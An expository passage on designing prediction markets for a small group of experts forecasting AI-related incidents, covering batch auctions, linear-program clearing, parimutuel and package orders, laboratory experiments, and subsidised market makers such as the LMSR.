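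Ten active traders complete 8/9 of the full amount of trade in one round, while two do not trade at all. In this model the price stays at 0.20, so price impact reduces trade but not accuracy. With three or more traders, further rounds recover most of the lost trade, because the traders complete the same fraction of what remains in each round. Three traders complete 50% of the full amount after one round, 75% after two and 88% after three, while ten complete 99% after two. Price impact is therefore a modest obstacle if all ten people take part, but a serious one if only two or three do.

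Traders' effect on the price does more harm when they have private information. Kyle (1989), in *Informed Speculation with Imperfect Competition*, found that when informed traders allow for this effect, the price reveals less of what they know than it would if they ignored it.

### Why an empty market stays empty

Someone has to post the first offer, but doing so in an empty market is rarely worthwhile. Chen and Pennock (2007) point out in *A Utility Framework for Bounded-Loss Market Makers* that posting an order in a thin market reveals the trader's information with little chance of any benefit.

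Suppose an engineer gives C a 40% chance and finds no offers. She could post an offer to buy 100 contracts at 0.25. If there is a 5% chance that someone accepts, she expects to gain 0.05 × 100 × 0.15 = 0.75. If she doesn't post, there may be an even chance that someone later offers 20 contracts at 0.20, which is worth 0.5 × 20 × 0.20 = 2.00 to her. But if that seller saw her offer first, he would ask for 0.30 instead, which halves the value to 1.00. Posting would gain her 0.75 and cost her 1.00, so she waits.

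The other nine can make the same calculation. Some may also delay on purpose or bluff. Anyone who wants two linked contracts risks getting only one. The more contracts the organiser lists, the less likely two people are to be looking at the same one.

People also learn nothing from a market in which nobody trades. Glosten and Milgrom describe how a shutdown caused by adverse selection "feeds on itself". Insiders cannot trade, so their information stays out of the price, and everyone else remains afraid to trade with them. The market reopens only when the insiders leave or their information comes out some other way, which could take years if the information is an AI company's internal test results.

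### Timing and motive

Some of these problems occur because people arrive at different times. Suppose Ruth is willing to buy on Monday and Daniel to sell on Thursday, and neither wants to leave an offer standing. A batch auction that holds their orders until Friday lets them trade with each other. It also reduces price impact if it gathers ten traders instead of three. Rostek and Weretka report that when some traders know more than others, thinness can reduce liquidity under continuous trading, and that several exchanges have returned to more traditional systems for this reason.

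An auction cannot help if Ruth and Daniel have each decided that the bet is not worth making, because neither will submit an order. A sponsor can give them a reason to trade by adding money. At test result 3, their bet at 0.50 offers neither a gain, but both could accept it if the sponsor added 0.05 for each side. The money would not solve their timing problem, since Ruth's order could still lapse on Monday night.

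A sponsor can address both problems by spending the money on a market maker. Chen and Pennock explain that an automated one can trade with a single person, or with people who are never present at the same time. If it loses money on average, the traders as a group can expect to gain, so the no-trade theorem no longer applies. Adverse selection need not close the market either, because the sponsor's money covers the market maker's losses to people who know more. The sponsor is in effect buying their information, and needs to limit how much it can spend.

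## Clearing orders in batches and packages

In a batch auction, also known as a call market, the ten experts have until Friday evening to send in their orders on A. The exchange then clears all the orders together, so it doesn't matter who sends theirs first.

### One contract, one price

By Friday the exchange holds ten orders, five of which come from the earlier order book.

| Poster's own probability | Order | Limit price | Contracts filled |
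|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | Buy 60 | 0.40 | 60 |
| 40% | Buy 40 | 0.30 | 40 |
| 25% | Buy 30 | 0.20 | 30 |
| 20% | Buy 60 | 0.18 | 20 |
| 12% | Buy 30 | 0.08 | 0 |
| 5% | Buy 40 | 0.03 | 0 |
| 10% | Sell 20 | 0.18 | 20 |
| 8% | Sell 50 | 0.15 | 50 |
| 3% | Sell 40 | 0.10 | 40 |
| 2% | Sell 40 | 0.06 | 40 |

The exchange sets the price at which the most contracts can trade. At 0.15, buyers want 190 and sellers offer 130, so 130 can trade. At 0.18, buyers want 190 and sellers offer 150, so 150 can trade. Just above 0.18, the expert whose forecast is 20% stops buying, and only 130 can trade. The exchange therefore sets the price at 0.18, and everyone who trades pays or receives that price. The expert whose forecast is 20% gets only 20 of her 60 contracts, because buyers with higher limits are filled first.

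The expert who believes 65% was willing to pay 0.40 but pays 0.18. He would have paid the same with a limit of 0.25, so he had little reason to worry about setting his limit too high. In an order book, these ten orders could have traded at very different prices depending on when they arrived. The expert who believes 2% would sell at 0.40 if that offer to buy were already there, but at 0.08 if that were the best standing offer when he arrived.

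Sometimes more than one price clears the market. Without the order from the expert whose forecast is 20%, buyers want 130 contracts and sellers offer 130 at any price from 0.15 to 0.18. The exchange then needs a rule for choosing a price, such as taking the midpoint.

### Matching bids that have no counterparty

A trader who sells A at 0.18 puts up the other 0.82, which is the same as buying a contract on "not A" at 0.82. In every trade in A, the exchange therefore in effect issues one contract on A and one on "not A" for a total of 1 unit. Exactly one of them will pay 1, so the exchange takes no risk.

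It can do the same with any set of contracts that covers every state without overlap. Suppose three experts each want 100 contracts. One fears incidents caused by automated researchers and bids 0.12 for "A and C". Another worries more about existing kinds of AI agent and bids 0.10 for "A and not C". The third thinks an incident is unlikely and bids 0.81 for "not A".

Nobody is selling any of these contracts, and no two of the bids match each other. The closest pair, "A and C" with "not A", brings in only 0.93, and the exchange would owe 1 in two of the three possible outcomes. All three bids together total 1.03, so the exchange can issue 100 full sets, collect up to 103 units, and pay out 100 whatever happens. In an order book with a separate market for each contract, all three bids would stay unfilled until a seller appeared.

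Offers to sell can also be part of such a match. *Betting Boolean-Style* (Fortnow, Kilian and colleagues, 2003) gives an example in which one trader offers to sell, for 0.20, a contract that pays if two events both happen. Another offers to sell, for 0.10, a contract that pays if the first happens without the second. Together they can supply a buyer who bids 0.40 for a contract on the first event, whether or not the second happens, and the bid is 0.10 more than the sellers' combined price.

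### The clearing problem and its prices

With dozens of orders on different combinations, nobody could find these matches by eye. The exchange has to solve a linear program, meaning that it maximises a sum subject to limits that are also sums. For the three bids, let *x*, *y* and *w* be the numbers of contracts it sells on "A and C", "A and not C" and "not A", and let *z* be the number of full sets it issues. It chooses them to

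maximise 0.12*x* + 0.10*y* + 0.81*w* − *z*

subject to *x* ≤ *z*, *y* ≤ *z* and *w* ≤ *z*, with *x*, *y* and *w* each between 0 and 100.

The first three terms are the most the buyers would pay. The last is what the exchange must pay out, at 1 unit per set. The solution is 100 for all four numbers, which gives a surplus of 3. If A, B and C were all included, there would be eight constraints, one for each state, instead of three. Each would limit the filled orders that pay out in its state to the number of sets.

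Every constraint in a linear program has a dual variable, which measures how much the best result would improve if the constraint were one unit looser. Loosening the constraint for "A and C" by one unit is like giving the exchange a free contract on that outcome. The dual variable therefore measures what that contract is worth to the exchange, given all the orders, so it is a natural price.

These values also behave like probabilities. None is negative, because a free contract cannot make the exchange worse off. They add up to 1, because a free contract on every outcome saves the exchange from issuing one set. At these prices, the exchange fills every order whose limit is above the price, rejects every order whose limit is below it, and may fill an order exactly at the price fully, partly, or not at all. If everyone pays the dual prices instead of their limits, the exchange collects exactly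 enough to pay the winners, and the traders keep the surplus of 3.

In the three-bid example, though, the dual prices are not unique. If the exchange had one free contract on "A and C", it could issue 99 sets instead of 100 and still serve the first buyer in full. The surplus would rise from 3 to 3.09, so the contract is worth 0.09. But if the exchange had to give up one contract, the surplus would fall to 2.88, so the contract is worth 0.12. Any price in between is consistent with the orders, as long as the three prices sum to 1 and none exceeds its bid.

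| | Lowest price | Highest price |
|---|---|---|
| A and C | 0.09 | 0.12 |
| A and not C | 0.07 | 0.10 |
| Not A | 0.78 | 0.81 |
| A (the sum of the first two) | 0.19 | 0.22 |

The probability of A is uncertain by three points, which may not matter much. But the probability of C given A, which is the first price divided by the last, could be anywhere from 47% to 63%, so the prices don't clearly show whether automated researchers are the main source of danger.

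Partly filled orders narrow these ranges. If the third expert had wanted 200 contracts on "not A", the exchange could have filled only 100 of them, and the price would have to be exactly 0.81, because at any lower price he would want the rest.

### Parimutuel auctions

In parimutuel betting, familiar from horse races, the losers' stakes pay the winners and the odds depend on how much money is on each horse. *A Parimutuel Market Microstructure for Contingent Claims* (Lange and Economides, 2005) adapts this method to financial contracts by adding limit prices and orders that cover several outcomes at once. Goldman Sachs and Deutsche Bank used auctions of this type, which lasted about an hour, for contracts on inflation and other economic statistics. Like AI risk, these statistics have no underlying asset that a dealer could buy or sell to offset a losing position.

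To get a single set of prices, the organiser places a small bet on every state before the auction opens. That bet buys as many contracts as its size divided by the state's price. The exchange then sets prices so that, for every state,

contracts held by traders + organiser's bet ÷ price = total money collected.

When traders hold few contracts on a state, the organiser's bet must make up more of the payout, so the state's price must be low. Lange and Economides prove that only one set of prices satisfies the rule for all states at once.

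When the traders' orders leave a range of prices open, the organiser's bets decide the forecast within that range, so it reflects her own view. If she bets 1 unit on each outcome in the three-bid example, the prices are 0.12, 0.10 and 0.78, and A is at 22%. If she bets 0.05, 0.05 and 0.90 instead, the prices are 0.095, 0.095 and 0.81, and A is at 19%. Shrinking all her bets in proportion would not remove this difference, however small they became.

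The organiser's influence is greatest for unlikely states. Lange and Economides give an example of an auction with eight orders over five states, in which the organiser bets 1 unit on each state. The third state gets a price of 0.009, so her 1 unit buys 111 contracts, just over half of the auction's total payout in that state. If she had bet 0.5 on each state, the same eight orders would have produced a price about half as high. The price looks like a forecast of slightly under 1%, but it mostly reflects the size of her bet. Lange and Economides recommend that traders put in 1,000 to 10,000 times as much money as the opening bets. If ten experts put in 100 units between them, the organiser could bet at most 0.1 in total. Even then, the price of a catastrophe that nobody had ordered contracts on would mean very little.

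Opening bets are not always needed for a unique answer. In another example from the same paper, one trader wants 300 contracts on one state at up to 0.30, a second wants 200 on another at up to 0.40, and a third wants 100 on the last at up to 0.50. The only prices that leave no trader wanting more contracts are 0.30, 0.40 and 0.30, which Lange and Economides also get with opening bets. They give 0.25, 0.25 and 0.50 as one of many price sets that would fit without opening bets, but at those prices the first two traders would want all 300 and 200 of their contracts, and the auction has only 100 for each.

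Peters, So and Ye (2007), in *Pari-Mutuel Markets*, reached the same pricing rule by a different route. As Agrawal, Delage and colleagues (2009) describe the model in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Pari-Mutuel Information Market Design*, it comes from a call auction. It keeps the linear program's aim of maximising the exchange's worst-case profit, but adds to the objective a term for each state, equal to a small constant times the logarithm of the number of contracts the exchange keeps for itself. At the optimum, the price of a state equals the constant divided by the number kept, so the exchange holds as many contracts as if it had bet that constant on the state.

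Lange and Economides also argue that one combined auction gives more accurate prices than separate auctions for each contract, because an order for any contract affects the prices of all of them. In their model, combining the auctions reduces pricing error by 29%, the same reduction as from averaging two independent errors of equal size. As support, they cite British horse races on which parimutuel bets returned 28.7% more than bets with bookmakers. This is weak evidence, because it concerns bettors' returns instead of pricing errors and compares parimutuel betting with bookmakers instead of separate auctions.

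### Orders for several contracts at once

Many opinions about AI risk are about how events relate. Suppose an expert has no firm view on how likely A or C is, but is convinced that C's probability should be well above A's, because she thinks most automated researchers would never cause a disaster. With A trading at 0.22 and C at 0.28, she wants to buy 50 contracts on C and sell 50 on A. If C happens without A, she receives 50 units. If A happens without C, she owes 50. Otherwise, the two positions cancel out.

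In two separate markets, she might sell A and then find nobody willing to sell her C. She would be left with a plain bet against a disaster, even though she had no opinion on whether one would happen. This is partial execution risk, the danger that only some of a trader's linked orders go through. In a thin market, this risk can keep her from trading at all, which makes the market even thinner.

A package order removes the risk because the exchange fills a whole bundle of contracts in proportion or not at all. *Call Auctions with Contingent Orders* (2022) proposes a version for stock exchanges, in which a trader can order one stock to be bought only if another is sold. It finds that such orders would raise liquidity during the auction and reduce price swings afterwards.

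### Combined-value trading

In *Inducing liquidity in thin financial markets through combined-value trading mechanisms*, Bossaerts, Fine and Ledyard (2002) tested package orders in small experimental markets. They call the design combined-value trading, and Fine (2001) describes it at greater length in *Cooperative and Market-Based Solutions to Pollution Abatement Problems*.

Each order has three parts:

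- a limit value *v*, the most the trader will pay for the whole package, or a negative number if she demands payment
- a list of quantities *q*, positive for contracts she wants to buy and negative for those she wants to sell
- a minimum fill *F*, between 0 and 1, which is the smallest fraction of the package she will accept.

If the exchange fills a fraction *f* of the order, she gets *f* × *q* and pays at most *f* × *v*. The expert with a view on the gap could submit *v* = 4, *q* = (−50 A, +50 C) and *F* = 0.5. She would pay up to 0.08 for each pair and accept any fill from 25 to 50 pairs. With *F* = 0 she would accept any fraction, and with *F* = 1 the order would be all-or-none.

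The exchange chooses the fraction *f* for each order so as to

maximise the sum of *f* × *v* over all orders,

subject to two conditions. For each contract, traders cannot buy more in total than others sell. And each *f* must be either 0 or somewhere between that order's *F* and 1. Any contracts left over go on sale at the market price in the next round.

Unlike in the earlier linear program, the exchange here issues no contracts, so buyers need sellers. An organiser could combine the two by adding full sets. She could also list a contract on each of the eight states. Fortnow and colleagues point out that if traders can only order packages of contracts on A and C, no package pays exactly when both happen. One contract on each pays 2 if both happen, but also 1 if only one does. With contracts on the states, a bet on "A and C" is a package of the two states in which both occur.

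Once the exchange has set the quantities, it looks for a price for each contract. At those prices, every accepted package must cost no more than its limit value, and every rejected one must cost at least its limit value. If several sets of prices qualify, the exchange chooses the one closest to a reference price.

### When no single price works

All-or-none orders can make it impossible to find such prices. Consider three orders on A:

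- Ruth will buy up to 50 contracts at 0.30 or less.
- Priya will buy up to 10 at 0.12 or less.
- Daniel will sell 60 at 0.15 or more, but only all 60 together.

The three orders clear together. Ruth and Priya would pay up to 16.20 in total for contracts that Daniel would sell for 9.00, so the trade is worth 7.20 to the group. But Priya buys only at 0.12 or below and Daniel sells only at 0.15 or above, so no single price works for both.

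Fine's repair first works out what would happen if every order were flexible. Daniel would sell 50 contracts to Ruth, and any price between 0.15 and 0.30 would suit both, so the exchange uses the midpoint, 0.225. The other ten contracts trade only because of Daniel's condition, and each side trades them at its own limit price. Priya pays 1.20 in total and Daniel is due 1.50.

That leaves the exchange 0.30 short. It charges the shortfall to Daniel, whose condition caused it. He receives 12.45 for his 60 contracts, or about 0.21 each, which is still above his limit. If charging the inflexible traders does not cover the shortfall, the exchange sets slightly different prices for buyers and sellers. In the experiments, this kind of repair came up in only 8 of 412 rounds.

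### What the experiments found

Bossaerts and his co-authors wanted to explain an earlier finding that, in laboratory markets with few participants, trading in several securities at once stopped before prices reached the level that theory predicts. They suspected partial execution risk. To test this, they ran seven sessions with package orders at Caltech in November and December 1999. Each session had between 6 and 15 participants.

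The participants, mostly science and engineering students who had studied some finance, traded three securities. One paid 170, 370 or 150 francs (an experimental currency), depending on which of three equally likely states occurred. Another varied less, paying 160, 190 or 250, and the third always paid 100. Most participants started each period with an unbalanced holding, such as nine of one risky security and one of the other, so they could reduce their risk by trading. A period had ten rounds in the November sessions and seven in December. Each round was a batch auction that lasted 90 seconds, except for the first, which lasted three minutes.

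Theory predicts that at the right prices, the combined holdings of all participants offer the best available return for their level of risk. Fine measured how far prices were from that point after each round with trades. The gap usually narrowed over the first few rounds, and prices mostly settled before trading slowed. People seemed to stop trading because they had made the trades they wanted, whereas in the earlier markets they had given up too soon.

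Between 20% and 30% of the orders were for packages, and most of those were swaps of one security for another. Packages made up about the same share of the orders that went through, so asking for a package did not make an order harder to fill.

Prices can also move towards the predicted level by luck. To check for this, Fine simulated 200 price histories for each session by drawing at random from the price changes that had occurred in it. In five of the seven sessions, a random walk was unlikely to have produced the observed movement. Four of those results were significant at the 5% level and the other only at 10%. Fine also tested whether the prices of the three states moved towards the order that theory predicts, and could reject a random walk in only three sessions.

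The earlier thin markets, with 5 to 13 participants, ran a separate order book for each security. Their prices came close to the predicted level only in the later sessions, with people who had taken part before. Thick markets with 18 to 65 participants and separate order books did about as well as the small markets with packages. The better trading system therefore seems to have made up for having few participants, which is the most important result for a group of ten.

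The experiments did not randomly assign participants to the earlier or the new system. They compared sessions run at different times, and some people took part in more than one. Besides allowing package orders, the new markets cleared orders in batches, while the earlier ones matched them continuously, so the experiments cannot show how much of the improvement came from packages and how much from batching.

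A more basic limit for forecasting is that no participant had private information. Everybody knew that the three states were equally likely, and the experimenters drew the state only after trading had closed. People traded to reduce their risk, so the experiments show that packages help people rearrange their holdings, but not that packages help a market pool what different people know. A call market at Hewlett-Packard and a laboratory test by Ledyard, Hanson and Ishikida are closer to that problem.

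In the session on 30 November, prices moved away from the known probabilities. One of the states did not come up in any period, and by the fourth period participants apparently thought it was due. Its price rose above what its one-in-three chance could justify. A better trading system does not correct an error that most of the traders share.

Package trading has also worked outside the laboratory. In 1994 the Los Angeles area introduced tradable pollution permits, each valid for one year, one zone and one pollutant. That created 136 kinds of permit for relatively few buyers and sellers. A company planning a new plant needs permits for many years, and a permit for 2005 is of little use without the others. Fine found that companies used packages for such long-term planning, in a market that would otherwise have been thin. Companies that only needed to cover a surplus or shortage in the current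 year rarely used them. Experts who want to bet on A alone would also have little use for packages, but they would benefit if other people's packages brought more orders for A.

### How often to clear

Waiting longer between auctions brings more people to each one. If each of the ten experts has a 30% chance of looking at the market in a given week, a weekly auction gets three of them on average, while an auction every four weeks gets between seven and eight. The more traders an auction has, the less each one affects the price. In Rostek and Weretka's model, the frequency of trading also affects the outcome.

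Orders go stale while they wait to be cleared, which exposes traders to adverse selection. If an expert offers on Monday to sell A at 0.15 and AI agents break into a power company on Wednesday, anyone who reads the news before Friday can buy from him too cheaply. With an order book, he would at least see a new price soon after the news, which might prompt him to react. In a monthly auction, he has to remember an order he placed three weeks ago. The organiser can help by sending a reminder a day before clearing and letting everyone change or cancel their orders until then.

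Rare auctions also give people fewer chances to respond to each other. In the Caltech sessions, prices took five to eight rounds to settle. At one round a month, that would take five to eight months, and the evidence about AI would have changed by then. A ten-person market could meet for an hour once a month and clear orders every few minutes. With everyone present, the group could run eight rounds in one sitting, and no order would be more than a few minutes old. An extra meeting after a major incident would keep the price from lagging behind the news.

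Prices from the later rounds of such a meeting need careful interpretation. In the experiments, the exchange published prices even in rounds without trades, calculating them from unfilled orders. A few participants kept bidding far too little for the safe security, hoping that somebody would make a mistake, and these bids pulled its published price down. Fine's analysis used the security's known value of 100 instead. A contract on A has no such known value, so the organiser should publish the number of contracts traded next to each price.

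### The cost of many questions

Three questions produce eight states, which any laptop can handle, but the number of states doubles with each added question. Ten questions produce 1,024 states, twenty about a million, and fifty about 10<sup>15</sup>. The linear program needs a constraint for each state, so with enough questions it becomes too large to write down.

Fortnow and colleagues proved that no fast method is likely to solve the problem in general. For example, a trader might bid 0.50 for a contract on a long logical statement about fifty events. If the statement can come true, the exchange could owe 1 unit after collecting only 0.50, so it must reject the bid. If the statement contradicts itself, the exchange can accept the bid and keep the money. The exchange therefore has to know whether any combination of outcomes makes the statement true. Computer scientists have studied that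 question for decades, but every known method can take time that grows exponentially with the length of the statement.

How hard the matching is depends on the number of events and on whether traders accept partial fills.

| | Few events | Many events |
|---|---|---|
| Partial fills allowed | Fast | Slow in the worst case |
| All-or-none orders | Slow in the worst case | Slow, and even a proposed match is hard to check |

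"Few" here means that the exchange can list every state. Even then, it may have to try a huge number of combinations of all-or-none orders. Forty such orders have about a trillion subsets. If there are also many events, it is hard to prove that a proposed set of orders is safe to accept, because any one of a vast number of states might bankrupt the exchange.

These results describe the worst cases, and most real sets of orders are probably much easier to clear. Ten experts trading on three questions would never notice the difficulty. An organiser with twenty questions could still list all the states, but would do well to ban all-or-none orders. With more than about thirty questions, she would have to restrict the bets people can make.

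A small group runs out of matching orders long before computing time becomes a problem. Ten people who can bet on any combination of twenty events will seldom choose bets that fit together into a full set. Even when they do, their bids may not add up to the 1 unit needed for each set. If each of the three experts who wanted 100 contracts had bid 0.02 less, their bids would total 0.97 and no trade would take place, even though all three would still disagree and be willing to bet. Someone would have to add 3 units, with no chance of getting them back, to complete the 100 sets.

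## Subsidised market makers

A sponsor who wants a forecast of AI risk could add the 3 units that the three bidders lacked. She could fill every such gap herself, but it is simpler to fund an automated market maker, a program that will trade even with a single expert.

Even a well-designed market can need a subsidy. Aldridge describes a 1983 theorem by Myerson and Satterthwaite about a buyer and a seller who each know only their own value for a good. No trading system can make every worthwhile trade happen, keep both sides honest and leave them free to refuse, all without a subsidy. If an outside sponsor covers the deficit, a system can meet the other three conditions. The theorem concerns goods that people value differently, so it applies only loosely to contracts on A.

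### Paying for an improved forecast

The sponsor could pay each of the ten experts a log score, which would work even if only one of them knew anything about A. But she would pay ten times over and still have ten forecasts to combine.

Hanson (2003), in *Combinatorial Information Market Design*, proposed that the experts share a single score. There is always one current forecast, and anyone can replace it at any time. Whoever does so receives the score of the new forecast minus the score of the old one. Someone who changes the probability of A from *p* to *r* therefore receives

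*b* × ln(*r*/*p*) if A happens, and

*b* × ln((1 − *r*)/(1 − *p*)) if it does not.

This is the logarithmic market scoring rule, or LMSR. The liquidity parameter, *b*, scales all the payments. One of the two amounts is always negative, so each expert has to deposit what she could lose. An expert cannot change the forecast she replaces, so if she is risk-neutral and trades only once, she does best by reporting honestly, as with an ordinary log score.

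In the following example, *b* is 100 and the sponsor starts the forecast at 0.10.

| | Change in forecast | Receives if A happens | Receives if A does not happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 0.10 to 0.20 | 69.3 | −11.8 |
| Daniel | 0.20 to 0.15 | −28.8 | 6.1 |
| Priya | 0.15 to 0.12 | −22.3 | 3.5 |
| Sponsor's total payment | 0.10 to 0.12 | 18.2 | −2.2 |

If A happens, Daniel and Priya lose money for lowering the forecast, and their losses cover most of Ruth's gain. If A does not happen, the sponsor makes 2.2, because the group moved the forecast in the wrong direction. Her total depends only on the first and last forecasts, so a hundred traders cost her no more than one trader who moves the forecast to the same final value.

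### Cost and price

Ruth can get the same payments by buying contracts. If she pays 11.78 for 81.09 contracts on A, she gains 69.31 if A happens and loses 11.78 if it does not. The number of contracts is the difference between her two payments, and their cost is what she loses if A does not happen. Any change of forecast can be made as a purchase or sale in this way, so the shared score works as a market maker.

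Chen and Pennock recommend running such a program with a cost function, which tracks the money that traders have paid in. If *q*₁, *q*₂ and so on are the numbers of contracts sold on each outcome, the LMSR's cost function is

*C* = *b* × ln(exp(*q*₁/*b*) + exp(*q*₂/*b*) + …),

where exp(*x*) means *e*, about 2.718, raised to the power *x*. A trader pays the amount by which her purchase increases *C*. The current price of outcome *i* is

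*p*ᵢ = exp(*q*ᵢ/*b*) ÷ (exp(*q*₁/*b*) + exp(*q*₂/*b*) + …).

The prices always lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. The same formulas cover any number of outcomes, including the eight states of A, B and C.

If the program has sold nothing, A and "not A" both cost 0.50. To start A at 0.10, the sponsor records 219.7 contracts on "not A" as sold, although nobody holds them. Since exp(2.197) is 9, *C* starts at 100 × ln(1 + 9) = 230.26. After Ruth buys 81.09 contracts on A, *C* is 100 × ln(2.25 + 9) = 242.04. She pays the difference, 11.78, and the price of A rises to 2.25/11.25 = 0.20.

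Her first contract costs about 0.10 and her last about 0.20, for an average of 0.145. Splitting the order into ten smaller ones would not change the total, because the cost depends only on the starting and ending prices. If she sold everything back before anyone else traded, she would receive 11.78.

### Repaying an expert's time

If Ruth believes that A has a 20% chance, her expected gain is

0.2 × 69.31 − 0.8 × 11.78 = 4.44.

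This equals 100 × 0.0444, or *b* times the relative entropy of 20% from 10%, calculated earlier. The same holds for any trade that takes the price to the trader's own probability. She stops at 0.20 because every further contract would cost more than she thinks it is worth.

The sponsor's choice of *b* therefore determines how much traders can expect to earn from their research. If the unit is a dollar and Ruth needs two hours to form her view, at 100 dollars an hour, *b* must be about 4,500 for her expected gain to cover the 200 dollars of her time. She would have to put 530 dollars at risk.

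Small corrections pay much less. If the price is 0.10 and an expert believes the probability is 0.12, correcting the price earns her an expected 0.21 when *b* is 100. That is about a twentieth of Ruth's gain, for a price change a fifth as large. *b* would have to be about 95,000 for such a correction to pay for two hours of work. A sponsor with an ordinary budget should therefore expect errors of a few percentage points to remain.

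In a market on an unlikely catastrophe, the formula also requires much larger deposits from people who think it even less likely than from people who think it more likely. The expert who puts the probability at 2% can move the price from 0.10 to 0.02 and expect to gain 5.1, slightly more than Ruth. But he gains only 8.5 if A does not happen and loses 160.9 if it does, so he must deposit almost fourteen times as much as she does.

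### The sponsor's loss

The sponsor loses most if traders push the price of the outcome that happens close to 1. Her loss then approaches *b* × ln(1/starting price of that outcome). With *b* at 100, it is

- from a start at 0.50, at most 69.3 whether or not A happens
- from a start at 0.10, at most 230.3 if A happens and 10.5 if it does not.

Starting the price at 0.10 instead of 0.50 more than triples the sponsor's worst loss, but Hanson advises sponsors to start at their own probability because it keeps the average loss down. If a sponsor believes the probability is 10%, and traders eventually become certain of the right answer, she expects to lose 0.1 × 230.3 + 0.9 × 10.5 = 32.5. If she started at 0.50, she would lose 69.3 whichever answer was right. The difference of 36.8 is what she would expect to pay the first trader for moving the price from 0.50 to 0.10, which was already her own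 estimate.

Her likely loss is much smaller than any of these figures, because traders rarely become certain. If they leave the price at 0.20 and that is the right probability, she loses 4.44 on average. She must still set aside the full 230.3 until the contract resolves. If that is too much, she can reduce *b*, or stop the program from selling contracts on A above some price. A limit of 0.50 would cut the worst loss to 160.9, but the expert who believes 65% could not express his view.

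Part of the subsidy may go to whoever reads the news first. Suppose AI agents break into a power company and all ten experts agree that A's probability has risen from 10% to 20%. The first expert to log on expects to earn 4.44 by trading on news the sponsor could have read herself. To avoid this, the sponsor can pause trading and move the price to 0.20 on her own account, which costs nothing at the time. But if she moves it the wrong way, the traders who correct her can win more in total than the original limit on her loss.

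### Choosing *b* for ten traders

Risk-neutral traders with unlimited money would move the price to their own beliefs at any value of *b*, but real experts have limits. The table shows what happens if the price is 0.10 and each expert is willing to lose at most 20.

| *b* | Price after the expert at 65% buys | Price after the expert at 2% sells | Sponsor's worst loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.65 | 0.037 | 46.1 |
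| 100 | 0.263 | 0.082 | 230.3 |
| 500 | 0.135 | 0.096 | 1,151.3 |

With the liquidity parameter set to 20, one person can move the price almost anywhere, so the price mostly reflects the last trader's view. At 500, the most alarmed expert in the group moves the price by only 3.5 points after spending his whole budget. The sponsor would then risk over 1,000 units on a price that stayed close to the one she chose.

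Lasting disagreement is another reason to avoid a small *b*. Brahma and colleagues show that an LMSR price never settles if traders with different beliefs keep buying and selling. When *b* is 100 and the price is 0.15, buying 50 contracts raises the price to 0.225 and selling 50 lowers it to 0.097. When *b* is 1,000, the same trades move it only to 0.156 and 0.144. The upward moves are larger than the downward ones, which makes it harder to tell what probability the price is fluctuating around.

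An organiser can choose *b* by deciding which trades she wants to make possible. Suppose she wants three like-minded experts, each risking 20 dollars, to be able to raise the price from 0.10 to 0.40. Their combined 60 dollars must cover *b* × ln(0.9/0.6), so *b* can be at most 148. For three sceptics to be able to lower the price to 0.05, *b* can be at most 87. A value near 100 is a reasonable compromise, but with stakes this small, no value of *b* both pays for research and lets a few people move the price. If each expert could risk 1,000 dollars, *b* could be about 5,000, which would also pay for Ruth's two hours.

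Brahma and his co-authors report that practitioners regard setting *b* as a "black art", since one number controls the sponsor's risk, the depth of the market and how quickly the price responds to news. There is little experimental guidance. In *The Effects of Prediction Market Design and Price Elasticity on Trading Performance*, Blohm, Riedl and colleagues (2012) randomly assigned participants, mostly students, to six LMSR markets and analysed data from 323 of the participants. For three weeks, the participants bet on which five of 24 ideas for improving SAP's business software an expert panel had ranked highest. In three of the markets, participants traded all the ideas together. In the other three, each idea had its own small market, where participants could also bet against it. Within each design, *b* was 219, 548 or 877, values meant for 40, 60 and 80 active traders respectively.

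Overall, *b* had no significant effect on how well people traded. It mattered only where each idea had its own market, and there the middle value, 548, worked best, possibly because it suited the number of participants. The markets with *b* at 548 had 54 and 64 participants in the analysis, close to the intended 60, while those with *b* at 877 had only 38 and 49 instead of 80.

However, the evidence is weak. The market design and *b* together explained about 8% of the differences in trading performance, and only one of the six markets produced a ranking that correlated significantly with the panel's. By another measure of accuracy, the two markets with the largest *b* came closest to the panel. The three settings also can't be extrapolated to a group of ten, because they lie on a straight line that reaches zero at about 27 traders.

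### Other automated market makers

The LMSR belongs to a family of risk-averse market makers. In Chen and Pennock's framework, a utility function assigns a value to each level of the program's wealth, and the program accepts any tiny trade that leaves its expected utility unchanged. An exponential utility function produces the LMSR. A risk-neutral program would never change its price, so anyone with better information could take unlimited money from it.

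A logarithmic utility function produces a different market maker, which suits rare events better. The table compares the two when both start at 0.50 and can lose at most 69.3.

| Price movement | Contracts needed, LMSR | Contracts needed, logarithmic utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 to 0.51 | 4.0 | 2.8 |
| 0.10 to 0.11 | 10.6 | 12.0 |
| 0.01 to 0.02 | 70.3 | 207.4 |

At prices near 1%, a stray trade moves the logarithmic-utility price much less, but near even odds it moves that price more. Chen and Pennock prove that among market makers that treat all outcomes alike and have the same worst loss, none can be deeper than another at every price, so such a trade-off is unavoidable. The logarithmic-utility version is also less convenient because it generally has no explicit cost formula for more than two outcomes, so the program must find each cost numerically.

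They also calculate the least that a sponsor must risk to guarantee a given depth. If moving the price by one point must always take at least four contracts, the sponsor of a yes/no question must risk at least 50. The LMSR with *b* at 100 meets that standard, but the sponsor risks 69.3. The cheapest design moves the price by the same amount for every contract, at every price. This makes it a poor choice for unlikely events, because anyone could double a price of 0.01 by spending 0.06. Doing so with the LMSR would cost about 1.02.

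With the liquidity-sensitive market makers that Othman and others developed, the sponsor doesn't have to guess how many people will trade. In the best-known version, *b* is a fixed share of the contracts outstanding. At a share of 5%, *b* is 20 when there are 400 contracts and 200 when there are 4,000, so the price moves easily at first and becomes steadier as trading grows. In *Who Aggregates Information?*, Zang, Andrade and Nakajima (2026) note that such designs build the market maker's loss budget into the pricing rule.

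The drawback is that the prices add up to more than 1, so nobody can read them directly as probabilities. At even odds and a share of 5%, A and "not A" cost about 0.535 each, so a pair that is certain to pay 1 costs 1.07. This surcharge can earn the sponsor a profit in a busy market. With ten experts, though, *b* would probably stay small, and each trade would keep moving the price sharply.

### The Bayesian market maker

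The LMSR sets its price only from the contracts it has sold. Brahma and colleagues extended Glosten and Milgrom's model to build a market maker that also estimates a contract's value from traders' decisions and tracks how uncertain that estimate is. A trader sees the current price, say 0.20, and asks to buy a certain number of contracts. The program quotes a price for that quantity, perhaps 0.24. If she accepts, she presumably values them at 0.24 or more. If she declines, she probably values them at between 0.20 and 0.24, and the program can use that information too.

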